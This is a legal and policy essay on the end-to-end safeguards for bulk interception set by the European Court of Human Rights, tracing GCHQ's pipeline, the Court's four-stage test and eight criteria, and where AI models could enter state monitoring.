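# End-to-end safeguards for bulk interception as a model for overseeing AI-enabled state monitoring

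## Bulk interception, the right to privacy and the places where AI enters

In bulk interception, an intelligence agency captures all the traffic on chosen communication routes and then searches it, without first naming the people affected. In targeted interception, the agency first names a person, device or address and captures only those communications. Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom are among the European states that intercept in bulk, mostly to gather foreign intelligence, detect cyberattacks and counter espionage and terrorism.

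European human rights law allows bulk interception under certain conditions. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) set out these "end-to-end safeguards" in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Officials must assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, an independent authority must supervise it while it runs, and there must be independent review afterwards. The case followed the 2013 leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and concerned GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. The Court found that the British rules then in force broke the European Convention on Human Rights because no independent body authorised the warrants and the controls on search terms were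 too weak.

In the process the judges examined, software matched and sorted messages for people to read. AI models, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, can now do much of the reading too. The easiest way to see where they could do this is to follow a single message through the older process.

### One email, from cable to report

Suppose a shipping agent in Lagos emails a buyer in Montreal. The network breaks the email into packets, small units of data that can travel separately and follow whatever mix of paths is quickest and cheapest. Some may cross a country where neither correspondent has any connection. Most of the journey between continents runs through fibre-optic cables on the seabed.

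Each cable carries several bearers, or separate channels, and an intercepting agency first chooses which of them to tap. The fullest public account of that choice comes from the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Strasbourg Court based its own description on it. GCHQ told the committee that one transatlantic cable held eight optical fibres carrying 47 bearers, each at 10 gigabits per second. About 100,000 bearers then made up the core of the global internet. GCHQ could access a small percentage of them, and at any one time it tapped only a fraction of those because it lacked the resources to process more. It ran surveys lasting a few seconds or minutes to find the promising bearers. The published text describes how the system works but redacts the actual percentages, so readers cannot verify its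 scale.

If the packets of the Lagos email travel only on bearers that GCHQ has not chosen, its bulk interception does not capture the email. If they cross a chosen bearer, either of two processing systems may pick the email up.

One system compares passing traffic with a list of selectors, the search terms an agency uses to pick out which intercepted traffic to keep. These are strong selectors, tied to an identifiable person or account, such as an email address (the committee called them "simple selectors"). If the shipping agent's address is on the list, GCHQ collects the email. If nothing matches, the system discards it automatically. The committee concluded that this process was in fact targeted, since the selectors related to individual targets. That is a fair description of what GCHQ keeps, but to make the comparison the system has to briefly hold a copy of everything on the bearer,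 including the messages of everyone else who shares it.

The email may be collected without anybody reading it. Even the list-based system collected more than GCHQ's analysts could handle, so they sorted the items by likely value, a step the committee called triage, and never looked at the vast majority.

The other system covers the case where nobody at GCHQ has heard of the shipping agent. It runs on a smaller subset of the same bearers, those most likely to carry material of interest. Processing rules discard most of the traffic, and complex queries then search the rest. A complex query combines several criteria, perhaps three or four, to find communications of interest without naming a person. The real criteria are blacked out in the committee's text, but an invented example would be messages in a given language, with an encrypted attachment, sent through a server in a given city. Combining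 criteria reduces the chance of a false positive, which is a flagged message of no real interest.

The hits form an index, which the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) likened to a page of Google or Bing results. An analyst uses the index to decide which emails to open. Analysts could write their own queries, but they could not browse the collected material freely, and nobody could open anything that was not on the index. The committee also compared the searches to a magnet that pulls the needles out of the haystack. If the analyst finds something in an email, the last step is an intelligence report, which GCHQ may pass to other parts of the government or to a foreign service.

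At every stage, the agency also handles communications data, which show things like who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what was said. Even though the text of the Lagos email might be encrypted or uninteresting, its communications data can reveal who the two correspondents are, where they are and what equipment they used. In bulk, such data let an agency map a person's social contacts, movements and browsing. The Strasbourg Court was therefore not persuaded that collecting communications data is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. It applied the same safeguards to the interception, retention and searching of both, but accepted that the detailed rules for handling the two need not be identical.

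### Article 8 and the two European courts

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. The right is not absolute, and judges ask a series of questions to decide whether a state has violated it.

The first question is whether the state has interfered with the right at all. The British government accepted that it had, but argued that the only meaningful interference came when GCHQ selected a communication for examination. The Strasbourg Court disagreed. It held that storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data is in coded form that only a computer can make intelligible. The intrusion is slight when a system captures packets and discards them at once, and it grows as the process goes on. It is therefore settled that Article 8 covers an agency's automated systems even when no human looks at the material. The Court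 did not have to decide how intrusive the work of an AI model is.

An interference must be "in accordance with the law". The measure needs a basis in national law, the public must be able to find that law, and it must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. For secret surveillance, this means that the law must set out for citizens the circumstances and conditions in which the authorities may use such powers, and how much discretion officials have. It does not mean that a suspect should know when the interception will start. The Court added that clear and detailed rules matter all the more because the available technology "is continually becoming more sophisticated".

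The interference must also pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security, and be "necessary in a democratic society" to achieve it. In surveillance cases, the Court considers lawfulness and necessity together and mainly examines whether the safeguards against abuse are adequate and effective.

The Court gives states a wide margin of appreciation, or latitude, in deciding whether they need bulk interception, and a narrower one in operating it. The judgment therefore allows bulk interception but restricts how governments conduct it. To apply the narrower margin, the Court divides the process into four stages and assesses national law against eight criteria.

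Two European courts rule on surveillance, and people often confuse them. The Strasbourg Court belongs to the Council of Europe, a larger organisation separate from the European Union. It applies the Convention, and individuals can bring a case there once they have tried the remedies available in their own country. The EU Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, is the EU's highest court and applies EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A German surveillance law may have to satisfy both courts. The United Kingdom has left the EU but remains a party to the Convention, so the Strasbourg Court is the relevant one for GCHQ.

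### Where AI can work on the same route

Automated analysis is the use of software to search, score, classify, translate or summarise data before a person does, or instead of a person. GCHQ was already using it in 2015 to match traffic against a list. AI models widen the range of tasks that software can do, and they could be used at almost every point on the email's route.

| Function | Where it can enter | What it does there |
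|---|---|---|
| Filtering | After capture, before the main search | Estimates how likely an item is to matter and drops the rest, in place of fixed processing rules |
| Speech-to-text | Before the search | Turns calls and voice messages into text that a query can search |
| Translation | Before the search, or at the index | Opens the item to queries and analysts in another language |
| Classification | During selection | Labels items by topic, tone, speaker or suspected threat |
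| Network mapping | During selection, on communications data | Links accounts by their patterns of contact and suggests new people of interest |
| Search by meaning | Beside or instead of complex queries | Finds items close in sense to a description, even if they share no words with it |
| Summarising | Between the index and the analyst | Condenses one message, or thousands, into a short text |
| Drafting | At the report | Writes a first version for the analyst to correct |

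All of this is already technically possible. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) writes that generative models can synthesise patterns, abstract, generate hypotheses, summarise and translate. The article calls generative AI the first cognitive technology that the intelligence services have had to absorb.

Search by meaning differs most from search by selector. A model converts every message into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the analyst's description, such as "someone arranging to move goods without customs papers", in the same way and returns the messages whose lists are closest to it. A strong selector either matches a message or doesn't, but a similarity search gives every message a score, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and moving it slightly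 can add thousands of people to the results. The agency can log the description, but why the Lagos email ranked twelfth and another ranked twelve-thousandth depends on millions or billions of learned numerical settings that no official wrote down as a rule.

AI summaries change the evidence an analyst uses to make decisions. In the 2015 system, she saw an index entry and then chose whether to open the email. With a fluent summary, she may feel no need to open the email, and if the model has mistaken a joke for a threat or attached a name to the wrong sentence, the error can end up in her report.

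### What agencies have confirmed

Much less is publicly known about how intelligence agencies actually use AI than about how they could use it. The most reliable public evidence comes from New Zealand, because an independent official with access to classified material compiled it. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026), the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, reviewed the country's security service and its signals intelligence agency. He found that they had used AI to enhance human capabilities or speed up slow work, such as triaging large, complex or unstructured data for further human analysis. Neither agency had enabled AI decision-making or relied on AI outputs for decisions. His public summary omits technical and operational detail, so it does not show whether the data included intercepted messages.

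The evidence on GCHQ comes mostly from one sentence in a speech. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full text of a lecture that the agency's director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026. She said that GCHQ was embedding frontier AI, the most capable current models, deeper into its operations to enhance algorithms, translate foreign languages and find "needles in haystacks" faster. She did not mention intercepted traffic explicitly, but she very probably had it in mind, among other things, because British officials have used the haystack as an image for bulk data for more than a decade.

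Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) also reports growing use of AI by public authorities, which its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes as a new challenge. Its inspectors now use a framework to identify the cases that fall within their oversight. IPCO oversees some 600 authorities, so the remark is weak evidence about GCHQ in particular.

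American officials speak more freely about AI, though partly about future uses. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades and wanted access to all the models (Defense One, 2026). A month later David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". His remark, reported in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), describes an intention more than a system. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes a specific example, an NSA language programme that automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant ones. That would make AI part of the interception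 pipeline, but the source is the trade press, not the NSA. The article also claims, about American intelligence more broadly, that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

Evidence that intelligence agencies use AI for summarising comes from a 2024 joint statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6, quoted in Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. They said that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to help pick out key information, though neither agency is its country's main interceptor of communications. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, also infers that intelligence agencies can likely use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. It acknowledges that it pieced this picture together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so network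 mapping with AI counts as likely but unconfirmed.

Two studies that GCHQ commissioned or co-commissioned show at least what the agency has been considering. In 2020 RUSI, a London defence think-tank, listed filtering and triage of bulk-collected material among the ways agencies could seek to use AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, examined how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to government decision-makers, meaning insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. Commissioning advice on this suggests that GCHQ expects to produce such material. None of these reported statements mentions search by meaning, despite its obvious appeal.

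### Safeguards built for selectors and analysts

There is a decent case that the Strasbourg safeguards already apply to these systems. The Court knew that the initial searching was mostly automated. It accepted that the stages may overlap or come in a different order, and it called for an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, with no exception for work done by machines.

AI changes some of what the judges could take for granted about the system in front of them. A strong selector is a line of text linked to a person, and an official can write down why it is on the list, but a learned ranking has no such line to justify. The Court also treated a message as first examined when an analyst looks at it, whereas a model can transcribe, translate and summarise the Lagos email well before that. The Intelligence and Security Committee's account was reassuring partly because GCHQ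 lacked the resources to examine everything it collected and left most items unread, even those of known targets. No statute set that limit, and software that can go through every item removes it.

Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, identify further problems in how agencies build and connect such tools. The data used to train a model may themselves be private, and the model's outputs are probabilities, not facts. When several automated systems feed into one another over a long period, intrusion can accumulate without showing up in the assessment of any single system. They also suggest that a tool that intrudes somewhat at first may reduce intrusion later, for instance by filtering out irrelevant emails before an analyst reads them. Anyone relying on that reduction would first need a way to measure it.

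Both the gain and the danger depend on the technology and on whether safeguards designed for selectors and human analysts can fit AI systems that rank, read and write. The answer may differ from stage to stage, from intercepting cable traffic to writing the report.

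## The European Court's test: four stages and eight criteria

The Strasbourg Court built its test for bulk interception out of an older one for telephone tapping. In 1990 it decided two French cases, *Huvig* and *Kruslin*, in which the police had tapped telephones to investigate crimes. It held that, to prevent abuse, a state's law must set out six things:

- the offences that may lead to an interception order;
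- the categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept;
- a limit on how long the interception lasts;
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material;
- the precautions for passing it to anyone else;
- the circumstances in which officials may or must erase it.

These safeguards suit an investigation that has a crime and a suspect, but the Court later applied all six to bulk interception. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), it rejected a complaint about German intelligence's "strategic" monitoring of telecommunications. In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), it ruled against the United Kingdom over the interception of telecommunications sent or received outside the British Islands. In both cases the Court accepted that a state may choose to intercept in bulk. It conceded in *Big Brother Watch* that neither ruling had expressly addressed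 how far bulk interception differed in nature and scale from the surveillance in earlier cases.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled twice on *Big Brother Watch* and on a parallel case brought by a Swedish foundation that litigates against the state. In 2018 one panel of seven judges found against the United Kingdom by a majority, using the six safeguards but rewording the two that fitted badly. Another panel cleared Sweden unanimously. The Grand Chamber, a bench of 17 judges whose rulings are final, then heard both cases on the same day. On 25 May 2021 it delivered its judgments in *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), applying the same new test in both.

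### Why the Court dropped reasonable suspicion

The parties disagreed most sharply about suspicion. The applicants in the British case, who included Amnesty International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, argued that an agency should need objective evidence of reasonable suspicion before using a search term that referred to a particular person. They also wanted judges to approve warrants, selectors and the choice of messages to examine, and the state to notify its targets afterwards where this would do no substantial harm. The British government answered that bulk interception exists to discover unknown threats, so a suspicion requirement would cripple it. The French government, which intervened in the case, similarly argued that the authorities generally cannot know in advance whose communications will be useful.

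The Court agreed with the governments that bulk interception need not require reasonable suspicion. It gave three reasons for treating bulk and targeted interception differently. First, bulk interception is generally directed at communications that cross borders, and often at people abroad whom the state could not monitor in another way. Second, states use it mainly for foreign intelligence and early warning, whereas most of the targeted interception the Court had examined served criminal investigations. Third, when an agency uses bulk interception against a known person, it applies a strong selector to traffic on the chosen bearers instead of monitoring the person's devices, so it gets only those of the person's packets that cross these bearers.

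The Court therefore concluded that two of the six safeguards, the list of offences and the categories of people, were "not readily applicable" to bulk interception. It considered reasonable suspicion "less germane" because bulk interception was in principle meant to prevent harm, not to investigate a specific target or offence. When GCHQ taps the bearer that carries the Lagos shipping agent's email, for example, it has no offence to name and no reason to place him in any category, and any suspicion of him would result from the search.

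The argument is much weaker once the agency has a person's address on a list. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, who agreed that the United Kingdom had broken the Convention but wanted stricter rules, wrote that the situation is then "largely comparable" to targeted interception. They proposed a looser version of the reasonable suspicion test. The agency would have to show an objective observer that the person may be engaged, or about to engage, in activities that infringe a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with people who are. The test would apply only when the agency singled out somebody it could identify, so it could still search for unknown threats. The majority's remark about devices does not really answer this proposal, since a person whose emails an analyst reads has little reason to care where the agency copied them. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque added in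 a separate opinion that a strong selector can also pull in messages that merely mention the target, which a tap on the target's own phone would not.

The Court replaced the two discarded safeguards with a call for detailed national rules on when the authorities may resort to bulk interception. It kept the other four, on duration, handling, sharing and erasure, as equally relevant to bulk interception. One reason it gave for adding to the list was that people now live so much of their lives online that the surveillance in *Weber* and *Liberty* must have been much narrower in scope than it is today.

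### Four stages and a rising scale of intrusion

The Court divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and communications data in bulk and keeps them for a time. Many belong to people of no interest to it, and it may filter some of them out at once.
2. It applies selectors and complex queries to what it has kept, and strong selectors may now begin to target individuals.
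3. Analysts examine the selected material.
4. The agency retains the material and uses the "final product", for instance in an intelligence report, and may share it at home or abroad.

The intrusion is slight when communications are captured but grows at each stage, and so does the need for safeguards. That need is greatest at the end, when the agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of a message. To support this view, the Court cited the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which had said that the main interference occurs when agencies process or access stored personal data.

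The rising scale determines how much protection a person gets at each stage, but four judges questioned it. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque called the Court's view of the intrusion at different stages "educated guesses", because the British government had not told the Court how many selectors it used, how many bearers it intercepted or exactly how it chose them. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak thought that the interference was already significant at the first stage. By then the state holds everything that anyone has sent over the chosen bearers, and the later stages could not happen without this collection. People who know that it probably happens may also become more careful about what they say and whom they contact.

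The same three judges noted that nobody had told the Court how agencies decide which traffic to discard. They reasoned that some criteria must exist and that the majority had not examined them. This gap matters more now than it did in 2021, because the complaint is stronger if an agency replaces fixed processing rules, which an inspector could at least ask to read, with a learned filter.

The scale also rests on the assumption that people do the most revealing work, late in the process. The applicants had warned that machine learning could make storage and processing highly intrusive even if no person viewed the data. The Court held that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards but did not say where on its scale such analysis would fall. That omission matters a great deal for software that processes communications before an analyst reads them.

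The end-to-end safeguards follow from this scale. One is an assessment of necessity and proportionality at every stage. Under the British rules of the time, for example, a minister had to weigh the size and scope of the intrusion against what it was supposed to achieve before signing a warrant, and consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably have produced the same information. The Court called these assessments, together with independent authorisation, supervision and later review, "fundamental safeguards" and the "cornerstone" of any system that complies with Article 8.

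### The eight criteria

To apply these principles to a particular country, the Court examines whether national law has clearly defined:

1. the grounds on which the authorities may authorise bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for granting authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
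5. the precautions for communicating it to other parties;
6. the limits on the duration of interception and on storage, and the circumstances in which officials must erase and destroy the material;
7. the procedures by which an independent authority supervises compliance with all of this, and its powers to deal with breaches;
8. the procedures for independent review after the event, and the reviewing body's powers to deal with breaches.

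Much of this repeats the 1990 list in a new order. Grounds and circumstances replace offences and categories of people, while handling, sharing, duration and erasure carry over. The Court added authorisation, supervision and later review, though these were not entirely new. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about secret surveillance of mobile phones, it had already considered supervision and remedies alongside the six safeguards.

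As Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak pointed out, the criteria require a state to have "clearly defined" rules on eight subjects but mostly do not specify what those rules must be. A law that let an agency keep messages for ten years would satisfy the wording of the sixth criterion if it stated that period clearly. The Court could reject such a law only by judging its safeguards inadequate.

The judgment contains some firmer requirements outside the list. For example, the authorising body must be independent of the executive, officials must separately approve strong selectors linked to identifiable individuals before an agency uses them, and agencies must keep detailed records at every stage. These requirements give the criteria most of their force. They mainly concern who must check a decision, and the Court specified much less about what that person should refuse.

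### The global assessment

The Court makes what it calls a global assessment rather than counting how many of the eight criteria a country meets. It looks mainly at whether the law as a whole contains sufficient guarantees against abuse and whether the safeguards run from end to end. It also considers how the system operates in practice and whether there is any evidence of actual abuse. A country that is weak on one criterion can still pass if the rest of the system makes up for it.

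This is close to what two of the intervening governments asked for. France wanted the Court to weigh any shortcomings against the existing guarantees, and Norway urged it to avoid absolute requirements. The applicants got less of what they wanted. The Court required independent authorisation, though not necessarily by a judge, and accepted that a state need not notify its targets if anyone who suspects interception can complain to an effective independent body.

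The Court's treatment of the grounds for British warrants is the clearest example of its method. A minister could order bulk interception in the interests of national security, to prevent or detect serious crime, or to safeguard the country's economic well-being where this was also relevant to national security. These grounds are wide. "Serious crime" included any offence for which an adult with no previous convictions could reasonably expect three years in prison. It also included conduct that involved violence, brought substantial financial gain or was the work of many people pursuing a common purpose. The Court relied on an explanation of "national security" by the commissioner who then supervised interception.

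The Court accepted that wider grounds for interception create more room for abuse. But it reasoned that narrow grounds protect nobody without checks to ensure that officials intercept only for a permitted purpose, and only where this is necessary and proportionate. It therefore considered the quality of those checks as important as the precision of the grounds, and concluded that a state may intercept on relatively wide grounds if sufficient guarantees elsewhere "compensate for this weakness". The Court did not decide whether the British grounds were acceptable in themselves, and it did not list their breadth among its reasons for finding a violation.

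I would not quarrel with the premise that checks matter, and neither did the dissatisfied judges.

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak objected to the conclusion, arguing that prior authorisation will necessarily fail to protect people if its criteria are vague or overly broad. If the permitted ground is simply "national security", an independent body will find few applications that fall outside it. On this view, precise grounds and strong checks depend on each other, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. That seems the better account of how authorisation works.

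Sweden's law lists eight purposes, including external military threats, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, serious external threats to infrastructure and foreign intelligence operations against Swedish interests. The European Court of Human Rights found the list clear enough, given that the system aims to uncover unknown threats that change over time. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque asked whether Sweden could monitor trade unions in a neighbouring country because a general strike there might disrupt its energy supply, or foreign football fans travelling to a championship in Sweden. The majority did not discuss such hypothetical cases, and the wording of the list does not obviously settle them.

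### Which safeguards can a state trade away?

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque complained in his opinion in the European Court of Human Rights judgment that if other safeguards can make up for a weakness in any one of them, it is unclear what the Court meant by calling some fundamental. He observed that the majority wrote that states "should" and "must" do various things, then diluted all these requirements in an overall assessment, "allowing for a trade-off among the safeguards". Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak wanted minimum standards to be "thick red lines", so that missing one would automatically violate the Convention.

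The Court ruled against both Britain and Sweden, each of which lacked a safeguard it had called fundamental. The British system had no independent authorisation, and the Court held that effective supervision and a robust complaints tribunal could not make up for this and the failings over selectors. In Sweden, a court authorised every operation in advance, but this did not make up for weak review afterwards. In each judgment, the Court wrote that the other safeguards had not compensated enough, which leaves open the possibility that those in some future system might, though it would be rash for a government to rely on this.

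The list of fundamental safeguards is a little uncertain. The Court's main statement of them does not mention internal approval of strong selectors, but in its conclusion on the United Kingdom the Court counts the lack of such approval as a fundamental deficiency. Four of the judges described this approval as one of three pillars of the system.

This uncertainty has a practical consequence for AI, though no court has yet ruled on it. Suppose an agency ranks messages with a model and cannot explain why one message ranked above another. The judgments support two opposing arguments about this case. The government could present the problem as a lack of clarity in the procedure for selecting material, the fourth criterion, and argue that frequent inspections compensate for it. A challenger could reply that nobody can assess the necessity and proportionality of a selection that nobody can explain,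 and that inspections cannot replace this assessment because it is a fundamental safeguard at every stage.

### The results for the United Kingdom and Sweden

| Criterion | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Relatively broad; acceptable only if other safeguards compensate | Clear |
| Circumstances of interception | Clear enough | Clear enough |
| Authorisation | Failed: a minister decided, without seeing the categories of selectors, and strong selectors had no prior internal approval | A court decides in advance |
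| Selection, examination and use | Adequate apart from the selector failings and an over-general ministerial certificate | Adequate |
| Sharing | Adequate | Failed: no duty to consider individuals' privacy before sending material abroad |
| Duration, storage and erasure | Largely adequate, but the actual, shorter retention periods were unpublished | Failed in part: no clear rule on destroying material that contains no personal data |
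| Supervision | Independent and effective | Effective |
| Review after the event | Robust | Failed: no effective independent review of complaints |

The British system failed at the start of the process and the Swedish one towards the end. Each country had roughly the safeguards the other lacked, and the Court cited the British complaints tribunal to show that Sweden could reconcile secrecy with reliable review. In practice, "end-to-end" meant that neither country's strengths made up for its failures.

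The judges found unanimously that the British system violated Article 8, and by 15 votes to 2 that the Swedish system did. The closer vote reflects a better system. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021), a press release on the case, the Swedish services had taken great care to carry out their duties under the Convention.

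The Court did not treat the three Swedish defects as equally serious. It thought the gap in the destruction rules could do only limited harm, because clear rules covered personal data. The gap in the sharing rules was worse because it could allow the agency to send seriously compromising information abroad mechanically, even if the information had little intelligence value. Weak review at the end of the process contradicted the principle that intrusion grows as the process advances, so that principle directly affected the result. The Court did not say whether any one of the defects would have been enough by itself.

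In the British case, the Court found by twelve votes to five that there was no violation in the rules under which British agencies received intercepted material from foreign services. The dissenters objected that independent authorisation disappears when another country does the intercepting. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque imagined one Londoner sending another a Twitter message through an American server. If GCHQ intercepts the message on the cable leaving Britain, an independent body must have authorised the operation, but that requirement does not apply if the NSA intercepts it at the other end of the same cable and gives GCHQ a copy. The example shows a limit of the staged approach, which begins when a state does its own intercepting.

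Neither judgment ordered a government to stop bulk interception. The applicants sought no damages, and the Court awarded only legal costs of €353,500 against the United Kingdom and €52,625 against Sweden. The Court assessed British law as it stood on 7 November 2017, so it did not rule on the system created by the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, most of which was in operation by the summer of 2018.

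### Does the test normalise mass surveillance?

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque voted to find both countries in violation, but he thought the reasoning would do lasting damage. The Court, he wrote, had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He objected that a list of procedures shifts the question from whether states may search everyone's communications to which formalities they must complete. Once a government has an authorising body, a supervisor and a tribunal, it can describe the surveillance of millions of unsuspected people as compliant with human rights.

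He called the case for bulk interception circular: it could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. He also denied that European practice supported it, citing the Court's own research that 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception explicitly or implicitly, while only seven operated it. These figures show that bulk interception is far from universal, but they are weaker evidence of a shared principle against it. The 23 include Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, which may never have had the means or the need to intercept international cables, and an implicit prohibition may mean only that a state has not legislated for the power.

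Under his alternative, a judge would approve each bearer and strong selector, and an agency could search only for communications to and from a person whom it reasonably suspected of involvement in serious offences or activities harmful to national security. He would ban searches for "unknown unknowns". This would end complex queries of the kind GCHQ described, so an agency could no longer use them to find someone still unknown, such as the Lagos shipping agent.

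The charge is overstated as a historical claim, because the Court had accepted bulk interception in principle in 2006 and again in 2008, well before 2021. The new test was also stricter in at least one measurable respect, since Sweden's system passed unanimously in 2018 but failed by 15 votes to 2 in 2021.

The charge is stronger on the question of suspicion. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), a case about secret anti-terrorist surveillance, the Court had asked whether a measure was "strictly necessary" and, on Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's reading, had required individual suspicion. The Grand Chamber adopted neither requirement for bulk interception, even where an agency searches for a named person. Its judgment is also much clearer about the institutions governments need than about the purposes for which they may not intercept. It left the permissible grounds so open that Pinto de Albuquerque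 could reasonably ask how serious a crime had to be.

Whether the reasoning is circular depends partly on how often searches that begin without a suspect reveal dangerous people and attacks that would otherwise be missed. If they do so regularly, there is a non-circular reason for untargeted interception. If not, the objection is very strong.

### The evidence that bulk interception is useful

The Court had no doubt that bulk interception is "of vital importance" to states. It reasoned that terrorists, traffickers and hostile states work through international networks and use technology to avoid detection, and that cyberattacks exist, and can be detected, only in the digital domain. The Norwegian government told it that hostile actors change their devices and digital identities too quickly for an agency to follow them easily. The cyber argument is the most persuasive, because an agency looking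 for traces of unknown malware has no suspect, and a rule requiring it to name one first would prevent the search.

For evidence, the Court relied most on a 2016 British review of the operational case for bulk powers, carried out while Parliament was considering the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. David Anderson, a senior barrister, led the review as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outside expert who examines how Britain's terrorism laws work. He recruited three people with high security clearance: one who understood GCHQ's technical systems, an investigator who had used secret intelligence, and a senior barrister to challenge the agencies' evidence and case studies. The team examined a great deal of classified material and consulted oversight bodies, campaigning organisations and independent technical experts.

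Anderson concluded that bulk interception was essential. He drew two reasons from the classified material: terrorists, criminals and hostile intelligence services had become better at evading traditional methods, and nobody could predict which route a particular communication would take across the internet. His team considered targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products, but found that no alternative or combination of alternatives could replace bulk interception in obtaining the necessary intelligence.

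This is better evidence than a government's assurance because independent experts saw the secret material and had someone whose job was to challenge it. However, the agencies presented the case studies, and outsiders cannot repeat an assessment based on classified files. Anderson was also answering a question about capability. A power can be irreplaceable for obtaining certain intelligence and still intrude too much on privacy, which is what Judge Pinto de Albuquerque meant when he wrote that usefulness is not the same as necessity and proportionality.

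He cited contrary findings by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly and its Commissioner for Human Rights that indiscriminate mass surveillance had proved ineffective in preventing terrorism. The conflict is smaller than it looks because those findings concern only terrorism, while Anderson was assessing a power that agencies also use against cyberattacks and hostile states. Bulk interception might do a great deal to expose a foreign hacking operation even if it did little to stop a lone attacker with a knife. Separating these uses would have helped the Court decide which grounds for interception were justified, but it did not do so.

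The Court also stretched the British evidence to cover Sweden. In the Swedish judgment, it wrote that no alternative or combination of alternatives appeared sufficient to replace bulk interception "in present-day conditions". Anderson had reached this conclusion in almost the same words five years earlier, but about British agencies, and the Court cited no comparable study of Sweden.

An agency also cannot use the finding to justify AI, because Anderson compared having bulk interception with not having it. If officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, an agency that wants a model to rank or read intercepted messages should have to show what the model adds at that stage and what further intrusion it causes.

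In proposals published in 2015, Anderson supported bulk interception only with strict additional safeguards, including approval of every warrant by a judicial commissioner. He also wanted the authorities to tie their stated purposes to specific operations or missions, and gave the example of attack planning by ISIL in Iraq and Syria against the United Kingdom. The certificates then in use could be worded as generally as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". The Court agreed that such wording was too general, but did not list it among the fundamental deficiencies.

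## Independent authorisation before interception begins

In 2015, British ministers were still approving bulk warrants alone when David Anderson proposed that a judicial commissioner should approve every one. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights required an independent check of this kind at the start of an operation, when officials are still defining its object and scope. The people affected cannot object at that point because they do not know about the operation, so the procedure itself has to protect them.

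The judges called judicial authorisation an "important safeguard against arbitrariness" but not a necessary one, although the Court has long considered it desirable in principle for a judge to control secret surveillance.

The authorising body must know the purpose of the interception and the bearers or communication routes that the agency is likely to intercept. It can then ask whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, and whether these routes serve the purpose. For example, if an agency says it is looking for arms traffickers in West Africa, the body can ask why the agency wants a cable that mostly carries traffic between Ireland and Canada. The authorisation must also identify the categories of selectors.

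### Why a minister's approval failed

The British application for a bulk warrant had to describe the communications to be intercepted, give details of the service provider, explain why the interception was necessary and proportionate, and set out, as far as practicable, which other methods the agency had considered and rejected. More than one official inside the agency reviewed the application, and the Court said that this internal scrutiny was "no doubt valuable".

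The main defect was that the Secretary of State, a member of the government, took the decision. Under the official code of practice, a bulk warrant would typically reflect priorities set by the National Security Council, a committee of ministers. The minister was therefore checking a request that served the government's own priorities, and a more detailed application could not have fixed that.

The Court was more lenient about bearers. The British government told it that naming particular bearers in a warrant would cause "serious impracticalities and difficulties", so the application described only the "sorts of bearers" involved. The judges noted this but did not list it among the system's fundamental deficiencies. A state can probably satisfy the Court by describing kinds of bearer, but the Court did not settle how detailed the description must be.

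### The United Kingdom, Sweden and Germany

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 added the independent approval that was missing. The minister still decides first, but the warrant cannot take effect until a Judicial Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, approves the decision. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality using the principles courts apply when they review official decisions, rather than simply deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide instead. A bulk interception warrant lasts six months and must state the operational purposes for which officials may examine the material. How much protection the commissioners' review adds depends on how hard they press ministers on national security,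 where British judges have traditionally been deferential.

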